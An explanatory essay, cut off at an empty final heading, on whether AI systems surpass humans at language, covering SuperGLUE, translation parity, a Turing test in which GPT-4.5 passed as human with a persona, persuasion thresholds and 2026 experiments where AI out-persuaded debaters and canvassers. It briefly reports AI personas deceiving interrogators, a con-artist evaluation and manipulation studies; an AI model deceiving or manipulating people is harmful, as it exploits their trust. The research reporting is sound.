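SuperGLUE is a well-known test of English language understanding. Its tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. In January 2021 Microsoft reported that its language model DeBERTa had scored 90.3, above the human score of 89.8. Microsoft had trained DeBERTa to fill in missing words and then tuned it for the SuperGLUE tasks, and it couldn't hold a conversation.

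In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where such human scores came from. By then people had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE, and the best machines beat them on six of its ten tasks. But for most of the tasks, the human score was based on five crowdworkers' majority answers to 100 test questions, while the machines were scored on the full test. For the yes-or-no questions, the human sample was 3% of the test.

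This matters when a lead is as small as DeBERTa's. The overall SuperGLUE score is the average of eight task scores and excludes the two diagnostic sets. If the crowdworkers had answered four more of their 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, their score on that task would have risen by four points and the human average by half a point, enough to erase DeBERTa's lead.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. In another task, "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" are both candidate answers to a question about motion, but the first is marked true and the second false. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a machine may gain them by picking up patterns in how the test-writers worked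 and reproducing their wrong answers.

Declerck and colleagues collect evidence that machines can score well on language tests by using accidental clues. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some models did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence. The test-writers had often used words like "not" to create contradictions, so a negative word was a clue to the answer. When researchers built new examples in which such clues pointed the wrong way, the accuracy of BERT, a well-known model of the period, fell to the level of guessing or below. Results on one of SuperGLUE's diagnostic sets, which covers many kinds of inference, suggest the same problem. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, people scored 76.6 and one of the five best systems on the overall ranking scored −0.4.

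ChatGPT, which could converse, scored well below the specialised systems at that time and had no superhuman scores. On a task of choosing the likelier cause or effect, it scored 58, while people scored 100. The specialised systems with superhuman scores in reading could not chat.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence didn't support claims of superhuman ability, but that without better tests nobody could claim humans were still ahead either. Today's models are far more capable than DeBERTa, though developers now seldom report their SuperGLUE scores. A higher score wouldn't settle whether they surpass people at language, because the benchmark's human score and faulty answers would be unchanged.

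### Translating the news

In 2018 *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that a machine translation system had reached parity with professional translators. Bilingual judges saw one sentence at a time and rated how well each translation conveyed the Chinese. The paper defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

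Two groups retested the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the machine's translations with the human ones, either sentence by sentence or as whole articles. Judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. A sentence can be fine by itself but wrong in its article, for example when a company's name changes between paragraphs or "he" should be "she". For fluency, they preferred the human version in both conditions.

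Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way checked where the Chinese text had come from. About half of it had been translated from English for the test. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, and it is easier to translate back into English. When they kept only the text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did, so Microsoft's choice of judges may have helped its system.

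The annual evaluation of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since produced stronger claims. In its 2019 round, judges scored a system from Facebook above the human reference for English to German, and people began to speak of superhuman translation. Toral also reviewed that round and rejected all of its claims of parity or superiority except parity for English to German. This exception suggests that, a year after the disputed claim, a system had caught up with a professional translation in one direction, for one kind of text.

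A machine that ranks above the reference in such an evaluation has beaten one commissioned translation. The translator may have been tired or working to a tight deadline, and the best translator in that language pair might have done much better. This limits what any ranking can prove about superhuman translation, however good the systems become. By 2025 the systems were good enough that WMT's organisers picked harder texts and subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

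Literature is one of the harder kinds of text to translate. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger compared published translations with those of language models up to 2024. The published translations were consistently better, and the models' were more literal and less varied. Automatic scoring programs mostly failed to detect the difference in quality. Languages with little written text are also harder, since a model has much less to learn from in Maasai than in German. Parity in translation therefore has to be established for each language pair and each kind of text, and the case for it is strongest in news and other everyday prose between major languages.

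### Passing for human

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 284 psychology students and paid online participants. Interrogators talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and the machines delayed their replies to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

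| Machine witness | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

When instructed to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the humans it was up against. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, leaves off full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know very much. Without the persona, the same model did far worse. Jones and Bergen don't think this counts against the model, since its developers could easily train it to behave that way by default.

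A perfect imitation of a person would score only 50%, so GPT-4.5's 73% suggests that it matched the interrogators' expectations of a human better than the human witnesses did. It doesn't show that the model was better than people at being human, which is hardly possible. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5 can't have won by simple tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person in every game. This is only partly convincing, because some people are stiff or evasive in a chat with a stranger, and a well-chosen stereotype could beat many of them.

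A system can also fail the test because its abilities are better than a person's. One that could explain any subject better than any teacher and answer in a hundred languages would have to hide this to pass, just as GPT-4.5 was told to hide what it knew as part of its persona. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. It can show that a system has matched an ordinary person, but not how far beyond that the system could go.

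Stolcke and Droppo had run a small version of such a test at a conference in 2017. They showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by a machine, and asked which was the person's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is about what guessing would produce. This is good evidence that the two made similar kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't show that either was accurate, because two equally bad transcribers could have produced the same result.

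The 73% does show that GPT-4.5 was better than students and online workers at one small persuasive task, convincing a stranger that you are human. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer conversations, paying people for correct answers and recruiting experts in AI or psychology as interrogators. Any of these might narrow the gap, since interrogators in this test mostly made small talk and rarely used the methods that worked best, such as saying something bizarre or telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

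### Errors the cases share

The most common error was to treat whoever was available as representative of humanity. Declerck and colleagues contrast language tests with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the human baseline came from crowdworkers paid an average of $3.60 an hour. Microsoft's transcribers were professionals, but they didn't know they were being tested and had no reason to take unusual care. The right comparison group depends on the claim, and a claim that a machine surpasses people in general should be tested against people who are good at the task and have a reason to try.

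Testers also used samples that were too short to reveal the machine's weaknesses. In the translation test, single sentences hid inconsistencies that were obvious in a whole article. In the transcription test, the short segments mainly handicapped the humans, who could have used the rest of the conversation to work out an unfamiliar name. Five minutes of small talk may also have hidden GPT-4.5's weaknesses, since it had little time to contradict itself.

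Some test material also happened to suit the machine, such as the Chinese text in the translation test that had originally been written in English. For reading tests, Declerck and colleagues report an example from outside SuperGLUE. A system that answered questions from memory got 76% right on a popular test, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. The familiar voices in Switchboard seemed to be another example, but the humans' results suggest that this familiarity made little difference.

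Finally, some of the claims treated a failure to find a difference as proof that there was none. Microsoft's definition of parity in translation makes this mistake easy, because careless judges or a small sample can hide a real difference. Jones and Bergen guarded against it by including ELIZA. Interrogators picked out the human against ELIZA 77% of the time, so they could evidently spot a machine. Their failure to spot GPT-4.5 is therefore stronger evidence that it was hard to tell from a person.

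## What evidence would show that a system communicates better than the best humans?

Nobody can test a system against everyone alive, so the claim that it communicates better than the best humans has to rest on a sample of people and an argument about the rest. A tester needs a stated task, an outcome that matters, and a comparison group of highly skilled people who are prepared and paid. Random assignment and blinding make the comparison fair. The tester should also run the comparison with and without holding the system to human limits, cover many topics, audiences and languages, follow people up weeks later, and imitate the conditions in which people normally communicate. Someone else should then replicate the result. A test that lacks some of these features can still be informative, but it supports a narrower claim.

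### The task and the outcome

A tester should first say what the task is and what it leaves out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. About 78% of the articles defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. A definition of "communicating well" would be contested too. Sosin's comparison of a model with ten friends lacks a clear definition, so one person might be judging wit and another general knowledge.

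Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring the parts of a skill separately. A system that explains a diagnosis better than a doctor may just know more medicine. A tester could have both work from the same notes to find out whether the system is better at explaining.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks on whether several tests measure the same ability. Scores on tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (discriminant validity). If the models that raise the most money for charity also change the most opinions, persuasion may well be a single skill. But if the models rank in the same order in mathematics too, the tests may just be measuring general ability.

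The outcome should be something that people want from the communication, or a good proxy for it. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the company's o1 model, includes a test called MakeMePay that doesn't measure any effect on people. One language model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays the mark, who has just received $100. The results therefore depend on how easily GPT-4o can be persuaded to pay, which may have little to do with how people behave. They also depend on what the tester counts. With its safety measures in place, o1 obtained a payment in more conversations than it did without them (27% against 24%), but a smaller share of the available money (4% against 5%).

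### The comparison group

To support a claim about the best humans, a study must compare the system with people near the top of the range at the task in question, and give them time to prepare and a reason to try. Whether models beat experts can depend on which human score is used. In another test in the system card, on troubleshooting laboratory work, every model did better than the median expert, who got 57% of the questions right, but none matched the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%.

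Some comparison groups are much weaker than either of these. SuperGLUE's crowdworkers are one example. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) mention a claim that an image classifier had overtaken people, which was based on a single human annotator. They recommend fair pay, trial runs to make sure people understand the task, and checks that participants are paying attention. They also point out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. A fundraiser's fortieth conversation of the day may be worse than the first, so the tester should allow breaks unless stamina is part of the claim.

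The human experts also need preparation that fits the task. A champion debater has practised for years, but perhaps never in a chat window with a stranger who doesn't care about the topic. A fairer contest would give the debater some practice in that setting, feedback on which conversations worked, and a bonus for good results. Readers can judge whether the contest was fair only if the testers report these conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, and what resources they could use. The same list would work for tests of communication.

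Random assignment prevents the system from getting the easier listeners. Suppose a company compares customers who chose its chatbot with customers who chose to phone. The callers may have had harder problems, so a higher satisfaction score for the chatbot would be weak evidence that it communicates better.

Blinding prevents people's feelings about AI from affecting the result. When OpenAI compared o1's answers to biology questions with those of human experts, it formatted the answers to reduce differences in style. It drew each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring ones. Evaluators with doctorates preferred o1's answer for accuracy 75% of the time.

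Blinding is harder in conversation because speed and style can give a machine away. A tester can ask participants at the end whether they think they talked to a person, then check whether the result differs between those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong. People usually know when they are using a chatbot, and may trust it more or less as a result, so testing how well a system would do in ordinary use also requires an open test, in which participants are told whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

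### With and without human limits

In an unmatched comparison, each side works as it normally would, so the system can produce several hundred words in seconds while the human has to think and type. In a matched comparison, the system works under human limits, such as a person's typing speed and message length. Cowley and colleagues build on a 2020 paper by Firestone, who advises testers to "limit machines like humans" and also to limit humans like machines. Firestone distinguishes performance from competence. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains, what people or machines achieve in a test may not reflect their underlying ability, because the task's design can distort the result.

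An unmatched comparison is right for a charity choosing between a chatbot and a fundraiser, because the charity doesn't care whether the system wins by tact or by typing speed. A matched comparison helps to explain the win. If the system loses its lead when it has to write as little as its opponent, the lead probably came from throughput, the rate at which a communicator produces written content. One of the 2026 persuasion experiments made this kind of comparison. According to Linch, debaters did as well as the AI once the researchers had coached them and capped the length of the AI's messages.

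A system that out-persuades everyone only because it writes faster still has narrow superhuman performance at persuading, just as a chess engine is stronger than a grandmaster even though it examines far more positions. But it would be wrong to say that the system chooses its words better than people do, or to expect it to keep its lead in speech, where a listener can only take in so many words a minute.

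Matching the conditions can also make a comparison unfair, as it did when Microsoft's transcribers heard only short segments of each call. Similarly, a cap on message length could handicap a model trained to write at length, though it might do better after some training in brevity.

### Other topics, later dates and real conditions

A test covers only some of the possible topics, and the choice of topics can favour one side. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. In persuasion, a tester who picks obscure policies will probably see larger shifts in opinion than one who picks abortion, because few people have firm views on obscure policies.

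Audiences and languages matter for the same reason. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, o1 scored 92% in English and 75% in a professional translation into Yoruba. A model that persuades people in English may therefore not do equally well in Yoruba. And since the best human differs from one language or topic to the next, a system could have an excellent average yet come second to the best human in every one. Testers should therefore report results for each audience, language and topic as well as the combined result.

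Testers need to measure how much of an effect remains weeks or months later, because one that fades overnight is of little use to a campaigner or a doctor. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that remained two months later. This is good evidence that the effect lasts, but the experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show that GPT-4 was better than people. Short tests can also underestimate a system. OpenAI concedes that weeks or months of repeated contact with a model may have effects that its tests don't capture.

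Tests rarely use realistic conditions. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tests they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. In a typical persuasion experiment, the listener has agreed to take part and will be paid for staying. A canvasser at the door has to get the person's attention first, and that person may already have heard the other side's reply or may ask a neighbour about it afterwards. An experiment without these conditions shows only who is more persuasive once somebody is listening.

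Independent replication guards against mistakes and unintended bias. A developer that writes the scoring rules, recruits the humans and tests its own model makes dozens of small decisions, any of which could tilt the result. Only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some reported leads may be due to chance. A second team should use new topics and new people, since repeating the test with the same material could reproduce the original bias.

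### Observed outcomes and judged quality

Some outcomes can be observed, such as whether a donation arrives or whether a person who asked for help with a tax form fills it in correctly. With other tasks, such as translating a text faithfully or consoling someone tactfully, somebody has to judge the quality of what the system wrote.

Weak judges are a problem only when the evidence depends on their assessment of quality. Persuasion can be measured by whether listeners change their minds, however poor their reasoning. A judge of translations, by contrast, has to notice that a pun is missing or a legal term is slightly wrong. Suppose a system makes one subtle mistake on every page, the best human translator makes none, and the judge misses all subtle mistakes. The judge will call it a draw or prefer whichever version reads more smoothly. This may partly explain why professional translators saw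 a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did in a re-examination of Microsoft's claim of parity.

Judging gets harder as systems improve, because even the best human judge might miss some advantages of a system that translated better than every human. But recognising quality is often easier than producing it. Many people can tell a good joke from a bad one without being able to write a good one. Judges can also work in panels, take more time, or mark specific errors against the source text instead of giving an overall impression. Sometimes testers can measure an outcome rather than rely on judgement. For instance, they could give two translations of a bookcase assembly manual to different groups and count how many bookcases each group assembles correctly.

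Observed outcomes can also mislead, mainly because testers may measure the wrong ones. A change of mind is evidence only of influence, so a tester who cares about understanding has to measure that separately, perhaps with factual questions before and after the conversation. It would also help to show listeners corrections of any false claims and see how much of the change in their views remains.

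### How far above average the best people are

Experiments usually report that a system beat the average member of some group. Whether it also beats the best humans depends on how much people differ in the skill.

Assume that human skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. About two-thirds of people are then within s of the mean. If a system scores A, the share of people who are better than it is

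1 − Φ((A − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. On the same assumption, the best of a million people picked at random is expected to score about m + 4.9s.

Suppose the average person can shift listeners by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a system shifts them by 14. The table shows what follows for different values of s.

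| Spread of human skill (s) | People per million who beat the system | Expected score of the best in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | about 159,000 | 29 |
| 2 points | about 23,000 | 20 |
| 1 point | about 32 | 15 |
| 0.5 points | practically none | 12 |

Neither the average person's score nor the system's score changes from row to row, yet the system ranges from slightly above average to better than anyone. The two averages alone therefore can't support a claim about the best humans. This is one reason Cowley and colleagues ask testers to report how much the human participants' scores varied.

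Luck also makes people's scores differ, so its effect has to be removed when estimating s. Suppose individual listeners' shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each persuader talks to 16 listeners. Even if all the persuaders were equally skilled, their averages would have a standard deviation of 20 / √16 = 5 points by chance alone. If the persuaders' averages have a standard deviation of 5.4, the spread due to skill is √(5.4² − 5²), or about 2 points. A tester who used 5.4 as s would conclude that 23% of people beat the system in the example, when the right figure is about 2%.

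The bell curve is least reliable at the far end, where the best humans are. Testing fifty people can't show whether the curve is accurate at the one-in-a-million level. Skills that reward years of practice may produce a few people far better than the curve predicts, though this can't happen when a skill has a natural limit, such as transcribing without errors. The calculation helps to show when a claim is premature, but to establish the claim, testers would still need to find the people with the best records and test them.

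Win rates are easy to misread in a similar way. Suppose a system beats a randomly chosen human in 90% of contests, and that the scores of both vary normally with the same standard deviation s. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of s√2, so

Φ((A − m) / (s√2)) = 0.9

This gives (A − m) / s ≈ 1.28 × √2 ≈ 1.81, where A is now the system's average score. The share of humans above that average is 1 − Φ(1.81), or about 3.5% (about 1 in 29). With a win rate of 95%, the share is 1 in 100, and with 99% it is about 1 in 2,000.

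These figures assume that human scores differ only because some people communicate better than others. If half of the variance instead comes from people having good and bad days, a 90% win rate means that only about 1 person in 190 has an average above the system's. Judges' errors also hide part of the real gap, because they pull the win rate towards 50%. Even after these corrections, a 90% win rate is not evidence that the system beats everyone.

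### Levels that developers have written down

OpenAI has published a threshold above which it would call a model's persuasion clearly superhuman. The threshold applies to a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. People post an opinion there, others try to change their mind, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that succeeds. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 ratings.

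A model's "percentile" in this test is the probability that a random reply from the model is rated higher than a random human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile, and concluded that o1 did not outperform top human writers. Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, had reached only the 38th percentile, so the models had improved quickly.

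OpenAI's test measures how often a model's reply is rated more persuasive than a human reply, not whether the model is more persuasive than "82 percent of Reddit users", as the Ars Technica headline said. On the assumptions above, a model that just reached OpenAI's 95% mark would still write worse replies, on average, than the best 1% of the human ones. Evaluators also can't give a reply more than a 5, however extraordinary it is. On the other hand, the human replies had already proved persuasive, which makes them a harder comparison than a random sample of comments.

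OpenAI also had evaluators estimate how persuasive each reply would be, whereas the forum's deltas record that somebody changed their mind. The people who held the opinions never saw the models' replies. When other researchers secretly posted AI replies on the forum, GPT-4o ranked much higher than in OpenAI's test, according to Linch. A score above 95% in OpenAI's test would therefore show that evaluators usually find the model's short written arguments more persuasive than good human ones. It would not show that the model is more persuasive in conversation, changes minds lastingly or outperforms the best human writers.

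OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk, on a scale from "low" to "critical". It was one of four risks tracked in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the critical level, at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action". This is closer to a standard for superhuman persuasion than the ChangeMyView figure, because few if any humans could do it. It would also be very hard to test, since "almost anyone" includes hostile and wary people, and no ethical experiment could ask them to do anything seriously harmful.

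The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which is now neither a tracked category nor a research category, the group for risks that OpenAI is still learning to measure. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion doesn't fit the requirement for immediate or irremediable harm well, since opinions usually change slowly and other people can answer back. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

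Mowshowitz objected to the change and thought other laboratories should have added persuasion to their own frameworks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. After the removal, the framework no longer contains a level of persuasive ability that a new model could cross, but the removal isn't evidence that models are good or bad at persuading.

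Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists influence operations and election interference among the serious risks. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

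Google still has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which Google DeepMind (2025) added to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still marks the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

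The threshold is set against a world without generative AI, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model is better than the best humans. A model might reach it by talking to millions of people at once, even if it were no more persuasive than an ordinary campaigner. Being able to out-argue anyone alive about where to go on holiday would not be enough to reach it.

Google DeepMind's own research comes closer to the criteria in some respects. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a baseline without AI. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes before and after, as well as what they did. They distinguish a model's efficacy (how well its manipulation works) from its propensity (how readily it manipulates people). This design can show that a model adds something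 to the baseline, but to support a claim about the best humans, the baseline would have to consist of the best human persuaders.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check an announcement that a model had reached Google's threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

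## Do AI systems out-persuade the best human persuaders in experiments?

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than every group of people recruited, including champion debaters. Its lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, so it's debatable whether the result shows superhuman skill or just very fast writing. It's also unclear whether someone outside the experiments could have beaten the AI, because the data provide less evidence about exceptional individuals than they seem to.

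### Results before 2026

Evidence from 2025 was mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 debaters also received facts about their opponent (age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*). GPT-4 was more likely than the human debaters to raise its opponent's agreement with its position. But the humans were ordinary participants who earned nothing extra for being persuasive.

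In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for getting them right. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and pushed one of the answers, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with human persuaders. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when it pushed the wrong answer and 3.5 when it pushed the right one, but human persuaders pushing right answers already succeeded 85% of the time, which left less room for a lead. Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders didn't. Liu and colleagues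 think quiz takers learned that Claude was unreliable.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the two above, and found practically no average difference between models and people. Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But about three-quarters of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven compared single written messages rather than conversations.

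The humans in these studies were also often weak persuaders. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier studies found parity on political issues using messages from non-experts recruited online, whose writing can be poor. So the average of zero doesn't rule out that a newer model would beat experts in conversation, or that experts would have beaten the models of the time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The study included no human persuaders, but the researchers used its results to help set up the AI for the later contest with experts.

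Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use sympathetic questioning (deep canvassing), did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average, and using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.

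The same study tested an advantage that *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) expected AI to have, which is that a system could draft many replies and send the most persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind, and at every turn it picked the best of at least twelve. This raised the persuasiveness of the freely downloadable models they tested by 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model, went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points, so choosing among drafts seems to explain little of the strongest systems' persuasiveness.

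### The contest with experts

The 2026 paper reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners across four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Each rating was the average of their answers to three questions. The ten policies included returning the Parthenon Marbles, legalising assisted suicide and raising the state pension age. The platform randomly assigned each listener to a person or an AI without revealing which. Listeners could leave after two exchanges, but a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

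A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A persuader's effect is listeners' final agreement minus the control group's, adjusted for each person's starting view and the policy discussed. Without this comparison, the measured effect would include changes that happen just because people answer the same question twice.

The AI persuaders were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the fact-heavy instructions from the 2025 study. The human persuaders were in five groups. The last column of the table gives AI's lead over each group, with its 95% confidence interval.

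| Human group | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; the same prizes | 21 days' notice; 8 hours' paid research; 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
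| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation; the same prizes | About 16 hours' paid preparation in total; 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners and debaters were much better opponents than the crowdworkers behind most earlier claims about machines and language. The winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to persuade strangers on the same platform. The debaters averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue about. Persuaders had a good reason to try because their pay for each conversation depended on how their effect compared with the AI's.

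AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was smaller with listeners who already knew a lot about the issue. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their past listeners had changed their views, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Eight hours is a short time to change a style built up over nine years, so people might still do better with longer practice.

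The canvassers' result is harder to interpret. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job, but in a chat window the canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament. Perhaps experience gained in person doesn't transfer well to typing, in which case the 6.9 points are weak evidence of how persuasive they would be on a doorstep.

### Giving money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, because listeners can change their answer on a 100-point scale without giving anything up. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work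 had found that dense policy information was less effective at getting people to act.

Claude's listeners gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers' listeners, or just under 15 pence more each. Compared with the control group, Claude increased giving by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The first version of the paper put Claude's lead at 10.8 points, so the exact multiple is less certain than the finding that Claude did better.

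Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and helping the donor make a plan, even though Claude had instructions to use only one of them. This is some evidence against the idea that AI out-persuades people only by reciting facts, although people who had just decided to donate may have rated the whole conversation more favorably.

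The amount was tiny, and the listeners had received the money only minutes earlier. Canvassers usually have to persuade people to give money they already think of as their own, often every month. Still, the listeners did give up money they could have kept, and the canvassers were arguing for a cause their firm knew well.

### What remained months later

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with listeners months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, about 5%. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

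The 2025 study found more durable effects over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after one month. Both results fit a pattern in which opinions drift back as people forget the arguments or hear the other side. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories had a more lasting effect. This may be because people often hear new arguments about immigration but seldom hear anyone argue about the moon landings.

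The follow-up mildly supports the claim that AI communicates better than people, since the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one. It is also reassuring for anyone worried about mass persuasion, because a 1.9-point shift on a 100-point scale is small and took about 15 minutes of a person's attention. A campaign could repeat the conversation or hold it just before a vote, but the experiments don't show whether a second conversation would restore the effect.

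### Why AI won

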